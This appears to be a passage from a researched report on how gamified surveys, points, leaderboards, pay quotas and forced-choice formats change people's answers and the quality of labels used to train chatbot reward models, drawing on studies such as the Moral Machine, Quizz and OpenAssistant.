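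Sleep presents this as a large gain in feedback. It is certainly a large gain in volume, but few people have 35 favourite foods. After the first several, respondents were probably listing any food they liked and could think of before the time ran out. The plain question measures something closer to preference, while the timed one also measures how quickly people can recall foods. A company deciding which flavour of soup to launch could easily mistake quick recall for preference.

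Other tests in the same series changed the question more openly. Respondents rated 83 music acts on average when they were asked how much they liked each one, and 148 when they imagined choosing a playlist for their own radio station. Someone who loves experimental jazz might still leave it off the playlist to keep her listeners. Sleep's team also replaced a question about what clothes people like to wear with one about what they would wear on a first date. When a reader objected that these were different questions, Sleep agreed that the fun element "may well change the nature of the response", but argued that a richer answer to a slightly different question is sometimes more useful.

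That can be a reasonable trade if the new question is closer to the decision the answers will inform. A radio station choosing its playlist should probably prefer the second music question. For a chatbot, "Which answer would you send to a worried friend?" is livelier than "Which answer is better?", and might suit a product that gives emotional support. But raters would probably choose kind answers over blunt ones, and a reward model trained on their choices would score kind answers higher on tax questions too.

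Warnock and Gantz changed a question in a similar way. In the standard version, they asked whether people would recommend Birmingham "as a destination for an excellent food culture". In the gamified version, the survey writer could eat dinner in any city that night and asked whether people would recommend Birmingham. Someone could sincerely answer yes to the first and no to the second, because Birmingham can have excellent restaurants without being the best choice in the world.

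The physical action of answering a survey can affect people's answers even when the words stay the same. Stanford University's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* (2025) describes ten experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav with nearly 23,000 participants. In the first, half the participants clicked buttons and half dragged a slider, and everyone began from the same point on the scale. Slider users chose answers closer to that point. For example, they rated the statement "I am bossy" at 3.77 out of 8 on average, compared with 4.02 for those who clicked. When the researchers moved the starting point to the right-hand end, answers moved to the right.

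Brucks and Levav think that people form their judgement while they drag the slider, so they pay more attention to the options they pass. The effect is small, but it pushes answers in one direction, so collecting more answers won't remove it. If the effect carries over to labelling, a slider that starts at "A is much better" would give answer A a slight advantage. Starting in the middle would avoid favouring either side but might make preferences look weaker than they are.

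A similar effect might explain an odd result in the sports game that Harms and colleagues built. Answers in the game and the plain survey differed significantly on four of 61 questions, and about three would differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But all four were negatively worded statements in the javelin game, and people agreed with them less there than in the plain survey. The length of the throw set the answer, so the action may have influenced people much as dragging a slider does. The plain survey could also have caused the difference, since it showed these statements in large blocks of buttons, which make straight-lining easy. Harms and colleagues couldn't tell whether the game had removed a bias or added one.

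The personality game tested by Triantoro and colleagues may have changed the measurement much more. Their table of correlations shows a correlation of 0.93 between playing the game and a student's agreeableness score. Random assignment should produce two groups that are about equally agreeable, so the correlation should be close to zero. Unless the figure is a mistake, the game and the plain survey produced very different scores for the same trait.

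Swiping left or right, as on a dating app, also changes the question by allowing only two answers. Suppose 100 people rate a statement on a five-point scale and 20 choose each option. On a swipe screen, the 20 people in the middle have to pick a side, so the share who agree could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Swiping also hides the difference between strong and slight agreement. A company that switched to swiping and saw agreement rise from 40% to 60% might mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in opinion.

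Swiping itself may not harm the data. In a preregistered experiment with 602 people in the United States, *Swipe Right to Measure* compared swiping with an ordinary scale that also had two options. Swiping produced equivalent scores and did not significantly affect their consistency or validity. It was also slightly slower, and people didn't enjoy it significantly more. So the main drawback of replacing a five-point scale with a swipe is likely to be the loss of options, and the change may add little or no enjoyment.

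Collecting preference labels by swipe removes options such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers often discard this distinction before training anyway, but they need to have recorded it to check whether slight preferences are less reliable.

### Which measures moved

The table groups the results by what the researchers measured. "Mixed" means that the effects went in different directions across experiments, or appeared in some experiments but not others.

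| Measure | Overall result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Usually higher | Higher in the fantasy and sports games; no clear change in the restaurant survey or with swiping |
| Completion | Mixed | Much lower in the fantasy game; lower in the restaurant survey; better on mobile devices in the penguin game |
| Voluntary answers | Higher | More questions answered in the market research games; more location data volunteered |
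| Straight-lining | Lower | Fell by about three-quarters in the penguin game, and as much in the visual version without a game |
| Attention | Higher | Higher with memes and emojis; higher by students' own account in the personality game |
| Consistency on repeated questions | Slightly lower | Coins and streaks for reporting feelings |
| Quality as judged by other participants | Higher | Descriptions of locations |
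| Content of the answers | Sometimes changed | Sliders, timed lists and reworded questions |

Keusch and Zhang's review of published and unpublished studies found much the same division. Most studies reported that game elements made surveys more fun, interesting and satisfying, but the effects on completion, skipped questions, satisficing and the answers themselves were less clear.

The gap partly reflects what is easy to measure. Researchers can ask whether people had fun with one question at the end of a survey. Checking validity is harder, because researchers rarely have independent evidence of what respondents think. Labelling projects can sometimes check responses against known answers, because many of their tasks have a right answer.

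## Points, leaderboards and quotas in labelling work

Surveys usually reward people for finishing, while labelling projects more often reward each answer with a point, a coin or a few cents. The rule for awarding points therefore matters more in labelling. A score that counts labels gives people who care about it a reason to produce more labels, but it gives them a reason to produce good ones only if it also depends on quality.

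### Three ways to score a label

Suppose a website asks visitors to tag photographs with descriptive words. It could award a point for every tag, for every tag that another visitor also types, or for every tag that appears on an expert's list.

Counting every tag is simplest. But "sunset" and "asdf" earn the same, so the quickest way to score is to type fast.

The ESP Game, an early image-labelling game, paired two players and had each guess how the other would describe an image (Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2017, *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*). It rewarded agreement, so nonsense rarely earned points, because a stranger was unlikely to type the same nonsense. This also favoured obvious words. Two people looking at a photograph of a crying woman will probably both type "woman", but one may type "grief" where the other types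 "sadness". The game therefore had lists of "taboo" words that players couldn't use.

Scoring visitors against an expert's list rewards accuracy more directly, but the website doesn't need tags it already has. It has to hide photographs with known tags among new ones, as gold questions, so that visitors try equally hard on both.

| Points for | Easiest way to score | When the rule works best |
|---|---|---|
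| Every label | Answer quickly, without looking closely | People already want to answer well, and the project just needs more labels |
| Labels that match other people's | Guess what others will say | The most obvious answer is usually right |
| Labels that match a known answer | Learn to do the task, or learn to spot the test items | The task has a right answer, and experts have worked out some of them |

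These weaknesses matter only if people care enough about the score to exploit them. Someone tagging pictures for fun may ignore an easy way to cheat that someone paid per tag would quickly find.

### Points for every label

Mekler and colleagues tested the first rule with 273 people. Each person saw 15 abstract paintings for five seconds each and typed tags naming the emotions in them. One group used a plain version, and another earned 100 points per tag. A third group also saw a leaderboard with four invented rivals at 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The fourth had a progress bar with levels at the same scores.

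People entered more tags in all three game versions than in the plain one, and more with the leaderboard or levels than with points alone. But the game versions didn't increase their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task and enjoyment of it for its own sake. Mekler and colleagues suggest that the points worked as an outside incentive instead.

A 2013 paper included in Mekler's doctoral thesis, *The Motivational Potential of Digital Games and Gamification*, gives more detail. It reports 295 participants and seems to describe largely the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. People entered an average of 54 tags in the plain version, 66 with points, 74 with levels and 77 with the leaderboard. They spent about the same total time in each version, so those who saw game elements took less time per tag.

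The targets seem to have mattered a lot. Both the leaderboard and the levels had a goal at 10,000 points, or 100 tags. Only 2 of 71 people in the plain version and 5 of 83 with points alone entered more than 100 tags, compared with 17 of 73 with the leaderboard and 14 of 68 with levels.

*Gamification Absolved?*, a commentary on the 2013 paper, reports that tag quality rose significantly with game elements, while the 2017 paper reports no change. The results differ because the 2013 and 2017 papers measured quality differently. In 2013, the researchers checked the tags against a German dictionary. Nonsense made up 8.2% of tags in the plain version, 7.4% with points, 6.2% with the leaderboard and 4.9% with levels. In 2017, two people rated how well each tag fitted the painting's emotional content, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average ratings were between 1.37 and 1.45 in every group, with no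 significant differences.

The second measure is closer to the task people were given, because a tag such as "blue" passes a dictionary check even if it doesn't describe the emotion in a painting. The share of nonsense tags fell mostly because people added more real words. The averages imply that people typed about five nonsense tags each in the plain, points and leaderboard versions, and about four in the version with levels.

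People could have earned points by typing rubbish, but they didn't type noticeably more of it. They had little reason to, because the points couldn't be exchanged for anything. The only material reward was a raffle for gift coupons, which was open to everyone regardless of score.

The 2017 paper also found a correlation of −0.38 between how many tags people entered and how well the tags fitted. Perhaps people who entered many tags ran out of good ones, or careless people entered more. If extra tags tend to be worse, the game versions should have produced slightly worse tags on average. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a small drop.

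Telling people why a task matters seems to affect what they write rather than how much. In *Disassembling Gamification*, Mekler, Tuch and colleagues (2013) gave 172 people the same paintings to tag. Half earned points, and half learned that their tags would advance science by helping computers categorise the emotions in images. Points increased the number of tags but not the share that were real words. The scientific purpose did not affect the number of tags, but it raised the share of real words from about 93% to 94% and led people to use more emotional words, as the researchers had asked. The increase in emotional words is probably more important, since a gain of one percentage point makes little practical difference.

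In this experiment, unlike the later one, points made people enjoy the task more, but only if they hadn't heard about its scientific purpose. The researchers in the later experiment told everyone the purpose, including the people who used the plain version. The results are therefore compatible, since points may make a task more enjoyable when it seems to have no purpose but add little once people have a reason to do it.

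A paid workforce may respond differently. Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues, in *Qrowdsmith* (2023), asked 800 people from the research platform Prolific to count things like cars and bicycles in street photographs. They earned one point for each photograph they completed, however accurate the count. They had to complete either 1 or 11 photographs to get paid and could then continue without further pay, which nearly all did.

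In total, people did about 10% more unpaid photographs when the game elements were on, but the median person did fewer, which suggests that a few enthusiasts account for the increase. Maddalena and colleagues conclude that game elements reduced both the quantity and the quality of the work, compared with simply letting people continue.

Some workers who tried to leave were also offered a reward for labelling 11 more photographs. Of those offered another 50 pence, 35% accepted and finished, compared with 18% for extra points, 17% for a special badge, and 8% for the power to see another worker's answers. The last reward is also risky, because if annotators can copy each other, their agreement no longer shows that they reached the same answer independently.

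The most recent evidence comes from *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026), which describes seven sessions of labelling webcam images of Mount Fuji. The 22 participants, nearly all of them students paid by the hour, judged how visible the mountain was. In some sessions, they could see a "progress wall" with a leaderboard and a path up a mountain that marked the group's progress. About one image in ten already had a label from one of the researchers, which could be compared with the participants' labels. The table leaves out a session that lost its network connection.

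| Session (2026) | Setting | Progress wall | People | Median minutes spent labelling | Labels per hour | Exact match with the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Laboratory | No | 2 | 32 | 1,130 | 59% |
| 2 March | Laboratory | Yes | 4 | 105 | 582 | 46% |
| 3 March | Laboratory | Yes | 8 | 73 | 631 | 45% |
| 4–5 March | Remote | Yes | 8 | 118 | 397 | 50% |
| 18 March | Remote | No | 7 | 95 | 415 | 51% |
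| 20–21 March | Remote, alone | No | 1 | 125 | 584 | 53% |

The fairest comparison is between the two remote group sessions. People with access to the wall labelled for 24% longer, at about the same speed and with about the same accuracy. This looks like Mekler's result, where people also did more work of similar quality.

However, Bible and colleagues did not assign people to sessions at random, and they present the comparison as descriptive. The session with the wall was open for 4.1 hours and the other for 2.9, which could explain the whole difference in working time. The session without the wall also began with repeated server restarts. The software did not record whether remote participants looked at the wall. The laboratory sessions are even harder to compare, because the one without a wall had only two people, one of whom was running the session.

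### Points for correct answers

Counting only correct answers can still reward guessing. In *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) used online advertisements to attract unpaid visitors to multiple-choice quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. Some questions had known answers and were used to measure how much each visitor knew. The project aimed to collect visitors' answers to the rest, which had no known answers.

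Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich measured each visitor's contribution by the information in their answers. If a question has n options and a visitor picks the right one with probability q, with errors spread evenly over the other options, each answer provides:

Information per answer = log n + q log q + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (n − 1))

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. When a question has two options, a visitor who is always right provides 1 bit per answer, and one who guesses provides 0. Someone who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and someone who is right 60% of the time provides just 0.03. The visitor's total is this figure multiplied by the number of answers. (The version in Quizz also allows for uncertainty about q when someone has answered only a few questions.)

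Suppose one visitor answers 10 questions with 90% accuracy and another answers 100 with 60% accuracy. If the score counts correct answers, the first visitor gets 9 points and the second gets 60. But the first has provided 5.3 bits of information and the second only 2.9.

Quizz tested two kinds of score. When visitors saw a running count of their correct answers, they gave about 9% more answers and about 9% more correct ones, but the total information from each visitor fell by about 2%. When they saw a score based on information, they gave about 10% more answers and the total information rose by about 4%. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich think the simple count also encouraged people who knew little about the subject to keep playing.

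Extra guessing may not be the full explanation, because guesses add little information but shouldn't remove what a visitor has already provided. Some people may have answered less carefully once they were trying to raise their count. Quizz estimated each person's accuracy from their record, so the extra answers could also have shown that some earlier correct answers were lucky guesses. In any case, the differences between the two scores were small.

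Showing people the correct answer after each question raised the number of answers by about 15% and total information by about 23%, a larger effect than either score had. Telling people only whether they were right had a much smaller effect, which suggests that many visitors wanted to learn something. A project that collects opinions about chatbot answers can't offer this reward, because it has no correct answer to show.

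Leaderboards worked at first but later backfired. A ranking by percentage of correct answers was associated with about 7% fewer answers and 5% less information. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suspected that newcomers gave up because the best scores had become too high to match. In a small follow-up test, a leaderboard covering only the previous week increased participation. Mekler's experiment avoided this problem because its invented rivals' scores never rose.

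Quizz also shows the limits of a good scoring rule. The researchers hired some people at 5 cents per question and others by the hour, and promised both groups a bonus based on the information score. Most of these workers did barely better than chance but kept going, whereas unpaid visitors who did badly tended to leave. The paid workers lacked the knowledge to earn much of a bonus, but their basic pay gave them a reason to stay.

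### Points for matching known answers

Some projects that tied scores to accuracy have reported better results, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues built an image-tagging game called Wordsmith, described in *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives* (2015). Levels and badges depended on how many images people tagged, but players also earned bonus points for tags that matched known ones. The game rejected repeated tags and non-English words, and it banned a growing number of common words as players advanced.

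The known tags came from the ESP Game, where players had earned points by agreeing with each other. Wordsmith therefore rewarded people for agreeing with earlier players, and its "right" answers could include any bias towards obvious tags that the ESP Game had.

In the first experiment, workers earned 2 cents for tagging one image, either in the game or on a plain form. Those playing the game could continue without further pay, and they tagged 32 images on average. Agreement between people was 37.7% in the game and 5.7% on the plain form. The game's tags covered 52.5% of the known tags, compared with 42.9% for the plain form. But the plain form accepted only two tags from each person, and the game collected 34 times as many tags, so the game had a much better chance of covering the known ones.

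The second experiment used 2,200 images instead of 200, and workers earned 10 cents for tagging 11 of them. Agreement was again higher in the game, at about 10% compared with 6%, but coverage of the known tags was lower in all three versions of the game, at 41% to 47%, than on the plain form, at 48%. Feyisetan and colleagues note that the larger set of images made agreement noisier and lowered coverage, but the plain form used the same set, so this can't explain the game's lower coverage. The game may have led people to agree more while finding fewer of the known tags.

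A medical project tied the score to accuracy much more closely. In *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) used DiagnosUs, a phone app where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Participants drew lines over B-lines, streaks in a lung ultrasound that can be a sign of congestion. About a third of the images already had answers from five experts. After labelling each of these, participants saw the experts' lines and a score for how closely their own matched. These scores determined their leaderboard rank and whether they could win a prize.

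People couldn't tell which images counted until they had answered, so they had a reason to try on every image. In two and a half days, 214 people gave 21,154 answers. The two contests had a total prize fund of $200.

For each new image, the researchers combined the answers of the five people with the best recent scores. The combined answers matched the experts' consensus better than individual experts did, averaging 0.755 compared with 0.643 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. They also gave more accurate line counts.

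This doesn't show that the players had become better than doctors, because combining five answers cancels out some individual errors, while the experts competed alone. The researchers also used only 1,000 of the 13,939 answers to the new images, from 46 of the 214 people. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy increased with practice and that the average player eventually came close to the average expert, but some of this improvement may be because weaker players left early.

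The experiment had no version without a leaderboard, so it can't show that competition helped. Three of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the app. The project does show that a labelling game can produce accurate data when it teaches players, scores them on accuracy and throws out most of the answers. It could do all three because experts had agreed on where the lines were.

### Points and quotas in AI training

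Volunteer projects that collect data for chatbots have used similar rewards. In OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote chatbot conversations and ranked each other's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that people earned points for finishing tasks, with more for harder ones such as writing a reply. The site also had levels and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

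A reply could later earn more points if other volunteers ranked it highly, or lose points if they marked it as spam. Unlike a simple count of replies, this discourages people from submitting rubbish, but it also rewards writing whatever the other volunteers like. Among contributors who answered a survey, about nine in ten were men and the median age was 26, so a good reply that appealed mostly to older women would probably have scored badly.

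Aya, an open project led by the AI company Cohere's research lab, also had points and leaderboards. Nearly 3,000 contributors from 119 countries wrote and edited prompts and answers in 65 languages, and they could rate and correct each other's work. They mostly produced example answers rather than preference labels. Neither project randomly assigned people to a version without points, so we can't tell from the projects' size how much the leaderboards helped, or how they affected quality.

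Pay motivates annotators much as points motivate players in a game. Suppose a platform pays 50 cents to compare two chatbot answers. An annotator who spends three minutes on each comparison earns $10 an hour, while one who skims the answers in a minute earns $30. Paying by the hour removes this reason to rush but gives people a reason to work slowly, so companies may add timers or quotas, which can bring back the pressure to rush.

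In September 2025, the *Guardian* reported on contract workers who rated answers from Google's AI products. One described pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day, with about ten minutes for each. Reading two 500-word answers takes around four minutes at an ordinary pace. That leaves six minutes to check facts, compare the answers and explain the choice, which may be enough for a question about sleep but not for one about cancer treatment.

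A quota also affects when people stop, but the studies Maddalena and colleagues cite disagree about how. One found that bonuses for reaching milestones were the best way to keep workers going, another that people worked longer without an explicit target, and a third that workers often left once they had reached a fixed goal. Any of these could be true for a given project. But if annotators need 40 comparisons to qualify for a bonus, the least reliable labels are probably those just before the fortieth, when a tired person has a strong reason to continue.

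*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes how platforms usually catch careless workers. They admit people through a quiz and then test them with gold questions. The platform removes those who do badly and typically throws away all their answers. This gives people a strong reason to stay above the pass mark but no reason to do better. If the pass mark is 80% and an annotator can reach it by skimming, reading more carefully only lowers her hourly pay.

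AI has also made low-effort work harder to recognise. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. The study was small, and people have more reason to use a chatbot for writing a summary than for choosing between two answers. But annotators who have to explain their choice in writing have a similar reason to use one. If they ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer collects the chatbot's preferences instead of the human ones it paid for.

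### When the task is an opinion

Scoring works best where answers are right or wrong, but developers often need human labels for other kinds of question. Jin, Carman and colleagues distinguish objective questions, which have one correct answer, from purely subjective ones, where every answer is correct. Many questions fall in between, such as their example of whether a photograph shows someone in fashionable clothes. People can reasonably disagree about fashion, but anyone who says yes to a photograph with nobody in it is wrong.

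Comparisons of chatbot answers are often mixed in this way. If one answer about sleep recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, an annotator who prefers it for its accuracy has made a mistake, and a project can fairly take away points. If both answers are accurate but one is warmer, neither choice is a mistake. A project could still mark one as "correct", but annotators would then earn points by predicting the developer's taste.

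Sometimes this is what the developer wants. A company may hire people to apply its written rules on, say, when a chatbot should refuse a request. Scoring annotators against the rules makes sense in that case, just as it does with B-lines. It makes much less sense if the company wants to learn what people prefer, because the company would be paying annotators to hide their preferences whenever they differed from its own.

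Even a careful expert's labels may be too unstable to score annotators against. In the Mount Fuji project, the researcher whose labels served as the reference judged 232 images again three months later and changed 54% of the exact labels. If points had depended on matching the original labels exactly, the researcher would have lost points on more than half of the images. Broader categories were much more stable. Of the 161 images that the researcher placed on the visibility scale both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a split between good and poor views. Scoring only the broad category would be fairer, but it would give annotators no reason to make finer distinctions carefully.

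Developers can avoid having to decide which answer is correct by rewarding annotators for agreeing with each other, but this penalises people with unusual views. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a gentle answer, 30% prefer a blunt one, and each earns a point for matching another annotator chosen at random. If everyone else answers honestly, someone who prefers the blunt answer has a 30% chance of earning a point if she chooses it and a 70% chance if she chooses the gentle one. Even a careful, honest person has a reason to switch if she cares about the points and has a rough idea of what most people think.

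If half of the minority switch, 85% of the labels will favour the gentle answer instead of 70%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this raises the gentle answer's lead from about 0.85 points to 1.73, so the reward model would learn a preference roughly twice as strong as the real one. The rest of the minority would also have more to gain by switching, because their chance of matching someone by answering honestly would have fallen from 30% to 15%.

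Annotators who aren't sure what others prefer could coordinate on something easy to see, such as length. If they all pick the longer answer, they all match and earn full points without reading anything. A project that measured label quality by how often annotators agreed would record this as an improvement.

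## Games that collect moral and political values

A project that collects opinions can reward people without scoring their answers, for example by giving them a description of themselves to compare with their friends'. The designers of the Moral Machine did this deliberately. Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, describe it as a survey "engineered to encourage sharing, and modeled on personality quizzes".

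The site opened in June 2016 as a companion to a research paper and crashed within half an hour. It later reached the front page of Reddit twice, and YouTubers filmed themselves playing it. Within 18 months it had collected 40 million decisions.

### Thirteen crashes and a results page

A session has 13 dilemmas. In each, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and two pictures show what will happen if it stays on course or swerves. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor can open a written description before clicking on the outcome she prefers. She can't answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

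The player can't make the car stop safely either. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they left out such options on purpose, to make people face a difficult choice.

The site's cartoonish pictures are part of a careful experiment. Twelve of the dilemmas test six characteristics, with two dilemmas each for age, gender, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives at stake. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. Because of this variety, researchers can separate nine influences on people's choices, but they can't check reliability by repeating a question.

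After the last dilemma, a results page shows which character the visitor spared most often and which she sacrificed most often. It also compares the weight she gave each of the nine considerations with the average for other visitors, and she can share the results with friends. Anyone who plays a second session has therefore already seen other visitors' average preferences.

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each characteristic changed a group's chance of being spared, averaging over all the other characteristics. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones, or roughly three in four against one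 in four. Preferences for women, for pedestrians and for staying on course were weaker. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

In the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Edmond Awad says that some of the design decisions that helped make the site popular "were not ideal for a scientific experiment". The team wanted to know as much as possible about the participants but had to limit the number of questions and keep the text to a minimum. A survey about age, income, politics and religion was optional, and the team added it only four months after the launch. About 493,000 people filled it in, roughly a fifth of the more than 2.3 million who took part. But the site's popularity gave the researchers a sample large enough to study nine considerations at once,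 which they could hardly have done with an ordinary survey.

### An option to treat people equally

Asking people to choose between two crashes shows whom they would save, but not whether they want cars to distinguish between people at all. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the difference by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a plain survey. In the first, people chose, for example, whether to program cars to kill men and save women or to kill women and save men. The second added the option of treating the lives of men and women equally.

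When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but when they could choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, and equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray had excluded 647 other people, as planned, for failing at least one attention check. One check asked whether equal treatment had been an option, so it may have removed people who overlooked that option and favored men or women instead. The exclusions can't explain the result, because even if all 647 had been in the second group and none had chosen equal treatment, about 64% of that group would still have chosen to treat men and women equally.

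A bigger worry is the wording, because only the equal option left out the word "kill". Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the second version with 843 Americans and a blunter third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people would die, and one that also considered who those people were. Of these participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

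The Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that how a question is asked can affect the answers, and that their visitors couldn't state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that visitors could still act on one. Someone who thinks age shouldn't matter can ignore it and decide by something else, such as who is crossing legally. If millions had done this, age would have been at the bottom of the ranking. They also argued that asking about one characteristic at a time can't reveal how much weight people give it when it conflicts with others.

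The team observed that "treat equally" could just as accurately be worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even Bigman and Gray's moderately blunter wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The team also had unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each consideration, that visitors could adjust after the 13 dilemmas. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who used them, equality was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for species, number of lives, age or lawfulness, where people leaned clearly the same way as in the dilemmas. The answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but favoured equality on the slider.

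The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices. In Brucks and Levav's experiments, people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to its starting point. Some of the agreement between sliders and dilemmas may therefore come from where the sliders began. The team analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but a person can move a slider and still stop near its starting point. The result for social status, which supports Bigman and Gray, is more convincing because people had to move away from the estimate to produce it.

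The argument about ignoring age is sound and can be roughly checked. If 80% of visitors wanted cars to ignore age and decided on other grounds, while the other 20% always spared the young, the young would survive in 60% of the dilemmas and the old in 40%, a gap of 20 points. The actual gap was 49 points. The two samples differ, but many people who would tell a survey that age shouldn't count will probably still save the child when they have to choose.

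These answers don't have to contradict each other. A person can want cars to ignore age as a rule and still feel that, if someone must choose, the child should live. The Moral Machine team also raised the possibility that people's preferences on such questions are inconsistent and not yet settled, much like preferences formed while answering. Either way, it would be a mistake to read the forced choices as a policy that the public wants. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age, a rule that looks unpopular in the dilemmas but widely accepted in Bigman and Gray's survey.

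Forced choices can also make a preference look stronger than it is, because they record how many people lean each way but not how much they care. If developers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the 87.7% share who saved women, women would score almost two points higher than men, which usually indicates a clear preference. Yet nearly everyone who had the option declined to distinguish between men and women.

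### The crowd, the format and the fun

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to two options or three, so their experiment isolates the effect of the format. The Moral Machine's answers could also be misleading because of who visited the site, or because people took a shareable quiz less seriously than they would a plain survey.

Researchers have measured part of the first effect. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes them as predominantly young and male. Among those who filled in the optional survey, Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of some preferences but never reversed one. Bigman and Gray surveyed samples designed to resemble the British and American populations, and their two-option results closely matched the Moral Machine's overall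 pattern. The large share of young men therefore probably didn't create that pattern, at least in those two countries.

People's reasons for taking part are harder to correct for. *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments* (Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke, 2018) analysed 7,674 volunteers and identified five motives: boredom, fun, comparing oneself with others, learning about oneself, and helping science. As the title indicates, these motives were related to how much attention people paid. A results page that compares visitors with each other probably attracts people who want a comparison, and adjusting the sample for age and gender wouldn't remove any effect this has.

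None of these studies directly measured whether the playful format made people answer less seriously. The Moral Machine's results matched those of a plain two-option survey, which is mildly reassuring, but the two differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of playfulness.

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) varied the presentation more systematically. Participants, many of them students, decided whom a car should hit. The dilemmas appeared as text or as a realistic street, on a desktop screen or in a virtual-reality headset, and with more or less time to respond. In every version, people saved women in about 60% of cases, children in about 90% and the elderly in about 10%. The realistic street led people to value the elderly more in one of the two studies, but the differences were small overall. This is good evidence that such judgements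 change little with the way a dilemma is presented. It is weaker evidence about the effects of jokes, sharing or an audience, because virtual reality makes a crash more vivid than a cartoon does but not obviously more entertaining.

Not all the anecdotes suggest that play makes people careless. According to Awad and Dsouza, YouTubers became increasingly troubled as each new dilemma conflicted with the rules they had made up for earlier ones. A Reddit user called the site stupid because "the car should never change its track". A visitor who follows that rule may sincerely object to intervening or may just want to reach the results page, and their clicks would look the same in either case.

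### Using play to make people think

Some researchers instead use games to help people think harder about a complicated choice. In *Gamified online surveys*, Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid (2023) asked German-speaking Swiss adults to weigh ten wastewater objectives that no system could fully achieve together. The survey took 45 to 60 minutes.

In the game versions, respondents ran for mayor of a town called New Waterton. They chose an avatar, met a journalist and an engineer, and then defended their priorities to ten citizens in a bar. Half of the versions, both with and without the game, included feedback on consistency. Respondents in these versions completed two measures of their priorities, saw any disagreement between the results, and were asked to resolve it. With all four combinations of game and feedback, Aubert and colleagues could distinguish the effect of the game from that of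 the feedback.

| Version | Started | Finished | Removed for straight-lining or speeding | Lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 431 | 224 | 21 | 52.9% |
| Plain, with feedback | 614 | 243 | 24 | 64.3% |
| Game | 571 | 209 | 19 | 66.7% |
| Game, with feedback | 830 | 205 | 32 | 79.2% |

Both features increased dropout, the game by 14 to 15 percentage points and the feedback by 11 to 13. The game figure is less reliable because a server crashed while the game versions were running, and because those versions ran in autumn 2021, whereas the plain ones had run in spring.

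Apart from the crash, some people said they left because having to choose an avatar and a name seemed "unsafe and not serious". This is the most direct sign in these studies that a playful frame can make an exercise seem less serious, and it led people to quit rather than answer badly. Among people who finished the versions without feedback, about 9% were removed for careless answering in both the game and the plain version. With feedback, 16% were removed in the game and 10% in the plain version, a difference that could be due to chance.

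The version made little difference to how the 785 people who remained rated the experience, explaining only 1% to 5% of the variation in each aspect. The game felt slightly more playful and sociable, and the feedback raised the sense of challenge by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Aubert and colleagues concluded that they couldn't currently recommend gamification for surveys of the general public. They analysed dropout and experience, but not whether people's final priorities were more stable. Feedback on inconsistent answers might be worth losing some respondents if it leads the rest to views they would still hold a month later.

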